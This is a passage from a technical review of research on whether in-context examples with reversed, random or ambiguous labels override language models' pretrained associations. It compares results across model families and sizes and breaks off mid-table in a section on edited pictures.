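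Results from 2026 are mixed. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports that models consistently fail the martingale test, but those models were trained to choose between gambles and are very different from text classifiers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested general language models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one task, the models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior probability of each protein and the formulas for the likelihoods.

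Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. On average, they ended up giving the right protein a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the newer models' probabilities were almost exact. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it matched the Bayesian program once it could run code.

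Recent models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt states the prior and they can reason before answering. This does not show that they apply it to priors from pretraining, which the prompt does not state and the model may be unable to report. Many experiments with reversed labels also measure the probability of the label word without letting the model reason first, and Filbry and colleagues found the largest errors in this condition.

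### Why model size might matter

In several experiments, larger models responded more strongly than smaller ones to labels that contradict the prior. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation: small models use only the most important features of the input, while large models also use less important ones and so pick up more noise.

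They proved this for two highly simplified models. One has a single layer of linear attention (the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words) and learns to predict numbers from examples. Its size is the number r of independent directions in the input that it can use. After ideal training, a small model keeps the r directions in which inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If the correct answer depends only on directions that a small model already covers, a larger model of size r′ makes an extra error of about

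(r′ − r)/M × (signal + label noise),

where M is the number of examples and the other two quantities are variances. The extra directions contribute nothing useful, and the larger model fits chance patterns in them. More examples reduce the problem. If the answer does depend on the extra directions, the larger model has an advantage that can outweigh the noise.

The second model has two layers, and its size is measured by its number of attention heads, units that each detect a different pattern. The label depends on whether two hidden features match. If two of eight features are important and the small model has just enough heads to cover those two, it picks up half as much noise as a model that covers all eight.

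Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models of up to 70 billion weights on five classification datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. As they reversed a growing share of the labels, the accuracy of large models fell steeply, while the accuracy of small models changed little. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each review in another test, the 13-billion-weight model's attention stayed mainly on the review, while the 70-billion-weight model's attention covered both the review and the added sentence.

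The theory explains sensitivity to random errors better than it explains overriding a prior. Reversing only some of the labels adds noise, whereas a fully reversed set still follows a consistent rule. In the first simplified model, a rule and its opposite are equally common in training, so there is no prior for the reversed examples to contradict. The theory therefore cannot explain why a large model would follow fully reversed labels while a small one keeps to the usual mapping.

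Small models may also be slower to override a prior because they often misjudge whether a review is positive, which under Bayes' rule makes each example weaker evidence about the mapping. If a model judged only 70% of reviews correctly, a reversed example in the earlier calculation would multiply the odds by about 1.9 instead of 9, and overcoming odds of 99 to 1 would take seven examples instead of three. A larger model that judged reviews more accurately could then override its prior sooner, even if that prior were somewhat stronger.

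## Experiments that reverse the labels

Researchers can test whether demonstrations override a prior by changing the labels and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Since 2022, they have drawn seemingly incompatible conclusions from such tests. Some say that labels barely matter, others that only large models follow reversed labels, and others that models follow them only partly, however many examples they get. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran the experiments.

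### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested a milder change than reversal. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with a random one from the task's label words. The six models ranged from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion). The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection, paraphrase detection and multiple-choice questions.

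The paper's total of 12 models counts each model twice, once for each of two methods. The "direct" method compares the probability of each label given the input, while the "channel" method compares the probability of the input given each label.

Random labels lowered the models' scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model which label words to use, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

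This result is weaker evidence against learning from labels than it seems, because even a learner that used every label could end up close to its prior. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are correct. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a reversed example multiplied the odds of the reversed mapping by 9, and a correct one would divide them by 9. With random labels, these effects roughly cancel.

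Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong, on nine of the datasets. In a two-label task, this reverses the labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its improvement over zero-shot. This is better evidence that these models made little use of the labels, because every example contradicted the prior. However, some models had little accuracy to lose, because with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and one other model were no better than guessing on many classification datasets.

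Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test on nine datasets with ten models from the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families. They filled the prompt with as many examples as it could hold, between 13 and 140 depending on the model and dataset. This time, random labels lowered accuracy substantially. For Llama-2-70B, it fell by 34.8 points on SST-2 (the film-review sentences mentioned earlier), 28.6 on hate speech and 27.0 on financial news.

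They give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- Sixteen examples are too few, because the harm from random labels grows with the length of the prompt.
- Only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly.
- On some tasks, the earlier models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels.
- Accuracy can stay the same while the model's confidence falls.

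The last reason is probably the least important, since accuracy fell sharply in many of the new tests. Model size can't explain everything either. Llama-2-7B is only slightly larger than GPT-J, yet it lost 28.4 points on SST-2 with 140 randomly labelled examples. The number of examples can't explain everything either, since the first Llama-7B lost 24.6 points with 66 examples while Falcon-7B lost only 6.8 with 67. The remaining difference must come from how developers built and trained the two models.

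Kossen and colleagues also created a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They used 109 private messages that two of them had sent each other, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model a mapping it did not learn in pretraining, at least when no strong prior opposes it.

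The randomness of the labels may be important to the result. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that when all eight examples had the same label, models with up to 8 billion weights scored 12% or less on inputs from the other class.

### Reversed labels and model size

Wei and colleagues increased the share of reversed labels in steps from none to all. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, or 32 in total for a two-label task. The prompts gave inputs and outputs but no description of the task, so only the meaning of the label words conflicted with the reversed mapping. The researchers tested five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google.

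The clearest case of labelled examples overriding pretrained associations was text-davinci-002, the most advanced InstructGPT model in the study. Its average accuracy against the original labels was 90.3% when the examples were labelled correctly and 22.5% when all their labels were reversed. If it had switched every answer, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop that a complete switch would have caused. PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion weights, fell to 31% at its lowest. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, and small models in the other families changed little.

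Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a prior. This was surprising, since larger models presumably have stronger priors. But Wei and colleagues classed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes their conclusion partly circular. GPT-3's behaviour also suggests that something besides the number of weights was important.

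The task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective was also an exception. Every model's accuracy fell as more labels were reversed, even for the smallest model in each family. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the models link the words "subjective" and "objective" to particular sentences less strongly than they link "positive" and "negative", which would leave a weaker prior to override.

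Comparing reversed labels with meaningless ones helps to isolate the effect of the prior, because "foo" and "bar" have no earlier meaning that conflicts with the mapping in the examples. Models almost always did better with meaningless labels than with reversed ones. The largest difference was 74 points, for the mid-sized text-curie-001 on SST-2. This model could evidently learn a new mapping from 32 examples, so its failure with reversed labels must have come mostly from the meaning of the label words.

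Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on many language tasks phrased as instructions. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With reversed labels the advantage disappeared, and no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell clearly below 50%, even when every label was reversed. Instruction tuning improved the ability to learn arbitrary mappings but also strengthened the prior.

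### Learning curves with up to 140 examples

Kossen and colleagues found a way to measure, with little compute, how a model's predictions change as reversed examples accumulate. A language model predicts every token in a prompt, including the examples' labels, from the tokens before it. In a prompt with 140 labelled reviews, its prediction for the first label is zero-shot, its prediction for the second uses one example, and so on. A single run therefore gives a prediction for every number of examples from 0 to 139. Averaging over 100 random selections of examples produces a smooth curve.

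For tasks with more than two labels, they shifted each label by one. They labelled world news "sports", sports news "business", business news "science and technology", and science and technology news "world".

With reversed labels, the models' accuracy rose well above chance, including in models much smaller than those Wei and colleagues had found able to override a prior. But the models remained less certain than with the usual labels. The table shows how much higher the entropy of Llama-2's predictions was when the labels were reversed, with the longest prompt for each task.

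| Task | Examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 140 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Subjective or objective | 79 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Financial news | 73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 76 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| News topics | 45 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A difference of 0.52 is large for a two-label task, where entropy cannot exceed 0.69. With the usual labels, the entropy of Llama-2-7B on SST-2 must have been 0.17 or less, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.96 for the favoured label. With reversed labels, it must have been 0.52 or more, which corresponds to a probability of at most about 0.78. The model could have classified most reviews correctly in both cases, but with much lower confidence when the labels were reversed.

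The gap varied widely between tasks. On SST-2, the probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the correct label was typically only about 8% lower with reversed labels, so the examples came close to overwriting the prior. On news topics, it was about 60% lower. The news task had the fewest examples of the five, and the model had to learn four new label meanings at once. Judging subjectivity was again the exception, with hardly any gap for the smaller models. Together with the result from Wei and colleagues, these differences suggest that the strength of the prior for the particular label words matters as much as the choice of model.

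Entropy alone can also mislead, because a model that is already uncertain with correct labels can't become much more uncertain when they are reversed. On hate speech, the entropy gap widened with model size, from 0.10 to 0.26, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models had more trouble with reversed labels. The loss in log likelihood, which also depends on whether the answer is right, was smaller for the 70-billion-weight model (0.18) than for the other two (0.26).

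Kossen and colleagues argue that the gap is permanent, because the curves for reversed labels flattened before they reached the curves for the usual labels. This is good evidence for prompts of the lengths they tested, but weaker evidence for longer ones. The models could read at most 4,096 tokens, and if each further example has less effect than the one before, as in the formula from the previous section, slow improvement can look like a plateau.

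They also tried labels with no relevant meaning, replacing "negative" and "positive" with "A" and "B" or with "B" and "A". The models learned both versions about equally well, more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the reversed ones. We would expect this order if the prior helps with the usual labels, has no effect with "A" and "B", and hinders learning with the reversed labels.

### Telling the model about the reversal

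An obvious remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that the labels have changed. Kossen and colleagues placed one of three instructions before the examples: that negative means positive and positive means negative, to ignore all prior knowledge, or to flip the meaning of all answers.

The instructions that described the reversal helped models follow the reversed labels when the prompt contained only a few examples, particularly Llama-65B and Falcon-40B on SST-2. As examples accumulated, the advantage faded and performance sometimes dipped, possibly because the instruction was by then far back in the prompt. At the longest prompts, the advantage had disappeared, and the models still performed worse with reversed labels than with the usual ones. For Llama-2-70B, the instructions had surprisingly little effect at any prompt length.

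These were mostly plain pretrained models from 2023, which were poor at following instructions. Kossen and colleagues expected that more capable models might reverse all their zero-shot answers when told to. They doubted that this ability would help the models learn as well from reversed examples as from ordinary ones. But if the instruction alone produced the right answers, a user might not need the examples.

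### Examples near the end of the prompt

The same study changed the labelling rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts began with N ordinary examples and continued with N reversed ones, others used the opposite order, and others alternated between the two rules. After 2N examples, all three kinds of prompt had shown N examples of each rule, so a learner that ignored their order would make the same predictions in each case.

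The models' predictions leaned towards whichever rule came last in the prompt. When the reversed examples came last, they outweighed both an equal number of ordinary examples and the pretrained prior, which also favoured the ordinary rule. Kossen and colleagues report these results for tasks on which the models had learned reversed labels well, so the effect may be weaker on other tasks. Still, the results give users who have a few examples that contradict a wrong association a reason to put them at the end of the prompt.

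In the main experiment, every example in the prompt had a reversed label, so those in the most influential positions all contradicted the prior. Unlucky placement therefore can't explain the lasting gap in confidence.

### Small open models with up to eight examples

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, and he averaged the results over five random selections of examples. He concludes that models of this size cannot override the meanings of label words with a few examples.

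His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" that is zero by definition, as the first section explained. The accuracy figures in the appendix are much more informative. In a two-label task, every usable answer that is wrong by the original labels agrees with the reversed ones. The table gives the share of such answers on SST-2.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
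| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

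For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's main model, eight examples cancelled the prior but did not replace it. The base version, which has no instruction tuning, followed the reversed labels on 62.6% of reviews, compared with 91.9% accuracy when the labels were correct. By this report's definition, the examples overrode the base model's prior, though far from completely. They also overrode the prior of Mistral-7B-Instruct on longer film reviews, where it followed the reversed labels 63.0% of the time. The paper's data contradict its claim that no model of this size can do so.

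All eight curves were also still rising when the experiment stopped. The base Llama model gained 29 points between four and eight examples, more than in all the earlier steps together. The results show only that eight examples are usually too few, not what effect 30 or 100 would have had.

The wording of the prompt also made the task harder. Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a sentiment classifier and should label the review's sentiment as POS or NEG. A model that answered POS for an enthusiastic review was following that instruction, even if the examples reversed the labels. Some answers counted as failures to override the prior may therefore be cases of following the instruction, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

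In tasks with more labels, weakening the old mapping was easier than teaching a new one. On news topics, eight examples with rotated labels, only about two per topic, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original labels from 76.0% to 43.9%. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the rotated labels, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The remaining 35% matched neither mapping.

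Some results from the same tables support Min and colleagues' view that demonstrations can help even if their labels are wrong. Gemma-3-1B's score on SST-2 rose from 48.9% zero-shot to 84.0% after a single example with a reversed label. The example apparently showed the model what sort of answer to give, and the model then used its prior to choose between POS and NEG. In a test of detecting duplicate questions, eight reversed examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, not far below the 78.4% it reached with correct ones. Lin and Lee found the same pattern with altered addition problems, where the first examples made GPT-4 more likely to apply the familiar rule.

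### Models that are not transformers

The models discussed so far are transformers, which can use every earlier token directly when predicting the next one. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which might make it harder to use the details of individual examples. Hybrid models combine the two designs.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared seven models of these three types, each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They used the 16 classification datasets from Min and colleagues, with 4 to 32 examples.

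The share of correct labels clearly affected the accuracy of all the models, contrary to the original finding on the same datasets. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples lowered accuracy. These models were smaller than most of those Min and colleagues tested, and the effect appeared with 16 examples, so greater size or a longer prompt cannot explain it. The most likely cause is improvements in pretraining since 2022.

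In a separate test, Wang, Tse and Zhu reversed the labels consistently in both the examples and the test items. All seven models scored higher with examples than without, including Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, which had hardly benefited from correctly labelled examples. The transformers gained the most as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that every type of model can learn mappings that contradict its training.

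The measure compares each score with the zero-shot score on the same reversed labels, so a positive gain shows that examples weakened the prior but does not by itself show that they overrode it. Suppose a model gets 70% of items right zero-shot in a two-label task, and therefore 30% when the labels are reversed. If examples raise this to 45%, the gain is 15 points, but most answers still follow the prior. This baseline also explains how a model could benefit from reversed examples and not from correct ones, since a good prior leaves more room for improvement when the labels contradict it.

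### Longer prompts and newer models

Newer models accept far longer prompts than 2023 models did, so researchers can check whether the apparent plateau was due only to the limit on prompt length. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this question, included a task that used financial news with reversed sentiment labels. Liu cites it as showing that many examples can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples. Both descriptions could be accurate if the result depends on the model.

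Bigelow and colleagues reused the task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the probability of the rotated label as examples accumulated. The model eventually followed the new mapping, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to imitate a persona. The same model had reached only 52.6% with eight film reviews with reversed labels, probably more because the prompt was short than because of any fixed limit on what examples can change.

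The study does not show whether the examples overwrote the prior. Testing this would require comparing the model's final probabilities with those it reaches after the same number of correctly labelled examples, but the study's measure covered only the rotated labels.

A search found no reversed-label tests of the leading text models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is Wang and colleagues' study of models that take pictures as well as text, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. On a colour task, 16 demonstrations raised the probability of the correct answer close to 1 for pictures that contradicted the prior, but hardly changed it for pictures that agreed with the prior.

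This comes closer to overwriting than most results with reversed text labels, but the task was easier in one important way. The correct answer was visible in the picture, so the demonstrations only had to get the model to rely on the picture. With reversed labels, the input still supports the old answer, and the label's new meaning comes only from the examples.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues let models write up to 1,024 tokens before answering, to test whether reasoning helps. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did no better than the ordinary version at either 4 billion or 32 billion weights. They had expected this, because reasoning in words tends to add little to visual tasks.

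A model that reasons before answering might handle reversed text labels differently, because it can write down that the labels appear to be swapped and then apply the new rule like any other instruction. Most of the experiments in this section prevented this by measuring the probability of the label word immediately or by limiting the answer to a few tokens. They therefore measure how far examples shift a model's immediate response, and a current reasoning model could plausibly do much better. However, ordinary prompting still had this problem in late 2025. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting with examples alone still performed very poorly on a navigation task in which the answers "Yes" and "No" were swapped.

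### Why the studies disagree

Model size affects how well a model overrides its prior within some families, but it is a poor predictor across families. The largest GPT-3 model reached only chance level with 32 reversed examples, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with less than a twentieth of the weights, exceeded chance with eight. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average over several tasks and the other comes from film reviews alone. Even so, the results suggest that overriding a prior does not require hundreds of billions of weights.

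Evidence on the effect of model size within a family is mixed. In tests by Bigelow and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B adopted personas after a few examples, while models with about 8 billion weights often needed more. Among the Gemma models in the table above, however, the 4-billion-weight model followed reversed labels less often than the 1-billion-weight model. A larger model may learn better from examples but also have a stronger prior, and which effect is greater can vary.

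The most pessimistic conclusions come from prompts with few examples. With eight examples, most small models scored below 50%, but Kossen and colleagues saw models of similar size exceed chance with longer prompts. The number of examples needed also depends on the task, because a rotation of four labels requires more information than a swap of two. An experiment with only one prompt length can't distinguish a model that will never follow the reversed labels from one that needs a few more examples.

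Instructions affect the results both in the prompt and in training. Krishna Kumar's prompts asked for ordinary sentiment, while Wei and colleagues' prompts did not describe the task. That difference alone would make the reversed labels harder to follow in Krishna Kumar's study.

Instruction tuning also seems to strengthen the prior in most direct comparisons. Besides PaLM and Flan-PaLM, three other pairs differ mainly in this training. They are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-3.1-8B. With reversed labels, the log likelihood on SST-2 fell by 0.48 for Falcon-7B and by 0.70 for its instruction-tuned version. On hate speech, it fell by 0.19 and 0.52, respectively. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B had a wider entropy gap than the base version on SST-2 (0.48 against 0.39) but a narrower one on the subjectivity task (0.16 against 0.23). The base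 version of Llama-3.1-8B followed reversed labels more often than the Instruct version on four of the five two-label tasks.

Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed reversed labels better than any other model. The effect may depend mainly on what the training contains. Flan-PaLM was trained on many standard tasks whose label words had their usual meanings, which encouraged it to rely on those meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary label words restores much of the lost ability to follow reversed labels.

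The results of Wei and colleagues and of Kossen and colleagues on large models appear to conflict mostly because the two groups used different measures. Wei and colleagues tested whether reversed labels override a prior, while Kossen and colleagues applied a stricter test, whether the labels overwrite it. Several large models passed the first test but not the second. The two groups do disagree about small models, where later evidence favours Kossen and colleagues.

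The appropriate standard depends on how someone will use the classifier. If a program uses only the more probable label, a model that assigns that label a probability of 0.78 is as useful as one that assigns it 0.96. But if the program sends every case below 0.90 to a human reviewer, the less confident model would refer a typical case even though its answer was right, and most of the benefit of automatic classification would be lost.

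## Experiments that hide or contradict what the model knows

Reversed labels are an artificial test of wrong pretrained associations, because real datasets do not label praise as negative. A model can pass the test by swapping every answer, which would not correct a wrong association with a single cue. Wang and colleagues object to similar tests with pictures, in which the demonstrations labelled lions "dog". A model can learn such a swap as a rule about words, without drawing any more information from the pictures.

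Other experiments are closer to the case where a model has a wrong belief about a cue. Some use examples that fit two rules, some disguise the task so that the model can't apply its knowledge, and some use pictures that contradict common knowledge.

### Examples that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 models with 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every review labelled "1" was a positive film review and every review labelled "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The two rules gave different labels on the 1,200 test inputs. A positive restaurant review, for example, is "1" by sentiment and "0" by subject. The label words had no relevant meaning, so any preference for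 one rule had to come from the features.

The study compared davinci, a plain pretrained model, with text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model that followed reversed labels best in the previous section. Both models followed sentiment at least 92% of the time when the alternative was the review's length, its final punctuation mark, its capitalization or whether it contained a particular word. When the alternative was the review's subject, davinci followed sentiment only 56% of the time, while text-davinci-002 did so 92% of the time.

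The preferences were different on other tasks. When the label could stand for either the genre of a text or whether one sentence implied another, davinci followed genre 88.5% of the time, while text-davinci-002 followed the implication 65.9% of the time. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear overall preference.

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models use the other feature. The first was to replace half of the demonstrations with ones in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended feature. The other three, tried separately, were meaningful label words (such as "short" and "long"), an instruction that described the rule, and a one-sentence explanation before each label. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then used the feature other than sentiment.

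| Alternative to sentiment | No change | Separating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Capital letters | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

The same kind of evidence completely reversed one preference and had almost no effect on another. In the punctuation test, punctuation matched the label in all 16 examples, while sentiment matched it in eight. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, eight examples where the two cues disagree would overcome prior odds of more than 40 million to one. Either the model assigned practically no prior probability to a rule about punctuation, or it did not detect punctuation as a possible cue. Si and colleagues suspect that some features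 are harder for models to recognise.

The result for explanations gives some support to this. When the prompt included explanations, the model also wrote one for each test review, stating how the review ended, and then gave a label. This raised its use of punctuation to 49.5%, which removed its preference for sentiment but did not make it prefer punctuation.

Instruction tuning again seems to have strengthened a prior, since the separating examples led davinci to follow punctuation 26.9% of the time. But instructions helped text-davinci-002 far more. Averaged over all tasks, they increased its use of the alternative feature by 24 points, while davinci's use fell by 2.

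Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023 on models that are long outdated. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, used a similar design with versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. For example, they might call a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then ask the models about a yellow cube. The models generally grouped objects by shape rather than colour, especially when shown pictures. With written descriptions, the feature mentioned first had more influence.

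*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with demonstrations that identified the intended relation, such as that between a company and its founder. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights were more accurate with the identifying demonstrations, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Neither study repeated the four interventions, so we don't know whether a current model would still ignore eight examples about punctuation.

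### Disguising the task

If a wrong association causes errors, hiding the information that triggers it should improve the model's predictions. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models (three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5). The models predicted a molecule's solubility in water, its lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fatty substances rather than water) or its atomization energy (the energy needed to break it into separate atoms). The input was a SMILES string, which encodes a molecule's structure in text, such as "c1ccccc1" for benzene.

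This task is regression rather than classification, because the answer is a number. Busch and colleagues scored the models by the correlation between predicted and true values, where 100% is a perfect linear relationship. The task has no label words and no point at which an answer switches from one label to another, so the results apply to classification only by analogy.

They disguised the task at six levels.

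| Level | Property in the prompt | Values | Structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named, e.g. "log solubility" | Original | Original |
| 2 | Named | Transformed | Original |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Transformed | Original |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Disguised |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Transformed | Disguised |

The researchers transformed the values by reversing their order and rescaling them to run from 0 to 100. They disguised the structures by replacing each chemical symbol with an arbitrary character, which stayed the same for that symbol throughout. This preserved the patterns in the strings, but the model could no longer recognise the chemistry.

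Before they disguised anything, they varied the number of examples for nine models and three properties, which gave 27 comparisons. Predictions were worse with 60 examples than with none in 19 comparisons (p = 0.026, where p is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if each comparison were a coin toss). Predictions were better with 1,000 examples than with 60 in 21 comparisons (p = 0.003), but better with 1,000 than with none in only 17 (p = 0.12), which could easily be chance. For the largest model in each family, however, predictions were better with 1,000 examples than with none in eight of nine comparisons (p = 0.02), by 18 points on average.

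Busch and colleagues conclude that 60 examples are enough to conflict with a model's knowledge but too few to correct it. This is plausible, but their prompts differed in more than the number of examples. When they gave no examples, they named the dataset and requested a number straight away. When they gave examples, they told the model to find similar molecules and calculate a weighted average of their values. This method could do badly even without any conflict, because a set of 60 molecules may contain few that are similar to the one in question. All nine models also worked on the same molecules, so the comparisons are not independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

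Disguise affected the three properties differently. With 1,000 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell from 72% at level 1 to 35% at level 6 for lipophilicity, but only from 96% to 93% for solubility, and it stayed about the same for atomization energy (68% and 71%). Across all the models, hiding the chemistry at level 5 made predictions worse in 21 of 27 comparisons (p = 0.003), so the hidden knowledge usually helped more than it harmed.

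The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on atomization energy. Its correlation rose from about 6% at level 1 to 44% at level 6, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 54 points for the improvement. Busch and colleagues suggest that the disguise suppressed misleading associations.

However, level 4 produced nearly the whole gain, 37 points, even though it leaves the structures readable. The original energies are large negative numbers, mostly between −500 and −2,500, and the transformation replaced them with numbers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 also did much better with the transformed energies. Without examples, models often predicted values near 100 or with the wrong sign. The harmful prior may therefore have been more an expectation about the size of the numbers than a wrong belief about chemistry, or the models may have handled the large numbers badly.

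Hiding a name also doesn't necessarily stop a model from using what it knows. Replacing the property's name with "molecular property" made no consistent difference in the main experiment. Busch and colleagues also tested 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which the models had memorised. When a model got the first digit right, it also got the second right 87% of the time with the property named and 83% without, compared with about 10% by chance. The models could presumably tell from the examples that the numbers were boiling points. Only disguising the structures brought second-digit accuracy close to chance.

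Classification results also suggest that the hidden knowledge is often useful. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), four language models' zero-shot accuracy on diabetes and spam data fell sharply without the feature names and task description. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues found in *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) that models needed fewer examples only when the prompt included both real column names and a task description. Including just one could be worse than including neither, particularly with many examples. Perhaps the incomplete information led the models to apply knowledge that did not fit the task.

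Grushina and colleagues used a scoring method that can conceal wrong priors. They measured how often a model ranked a positive case above a negative one, then replaced any score below 50% with 100% minus that score. A model that consistently ranked edible mushrooms as more poisonous than poisonous ones would therefore get credit for useful knowledge.

### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

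Wang and colleagues edited pictures so that one visible property was abnormal. For example, they added or removed an animal's legs, or turned an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. Two people checked each edited picture without knowing the intended answer. In the animal pictures, the misleading cue is the kind of animal, which suggests its usual number of legs, while the label words keep their ordinary meanings.

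On the counting task, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on edited and ordinary pictures combined from 33.0% to 53.7%. Accuracy rose from 4.2% to 35.8% on edited pictures and fell by about 7 points on ordinary ones. (Given the dataset's mix of pictures, these changes would raise overall accuracy by only about 14 points, not the reported 20.7, so the figures are not entirely consistent.) The model still got most edited pictures wrong, so the examples weakened its prior without overriding it. They did override the prior of Gemma-4 31B, whose accuracy on edited pictures rose from 21.3% to 70.1%.

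In another version, the prompt stated the misleading fact just before the question, for example "Dogs typically have 4 legs." This lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's zero-shot accuracy to 28.9%, but 16 examples still raised it to 51.0%. The gain was about as large as before, although the examples contained no such statements.

The table shows overall counting accuracy without examples and with 16, for a small and a large model from each family.

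| Family | Small model | None → 16 examples | Large model | None → 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | E4B | 30.0% → 29.8% | 31B | 42.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 30.0% → 36.0% | 32B | 33.0% → 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 30.0% → 25.9% | 27B | 30.0% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 31.0% → 26.1% | 32B | 30.0% → 31.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B | 30.0% → 30.7% | 38B | 30.0% → 30.6% |

Seven of the ten models scored exactly 30.0% without examples, probably because they gave the same default answers. None of the small models improved by more than 6 points. Three of the large ones improved substantially, but the other two hardly changed, so size alone was not enough.

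Across all five of the study's tasks, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones when given examples. If the examples had helped mainly by showing the model how to answer, they should have helped about equally with both. The 4- and 8-billion-weight versions had smaller gains that were less specific to edited pictures, which suggests that they mainly learned the answer format.

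Ordinary pictures often leave less room for improvement, so Wang and colleagues also changed the content of the examples. The next table shows Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on the counting task. The baseline differs slightly from the one above because in these runs the model always chose its most probable answer.

| Content of the 16 examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
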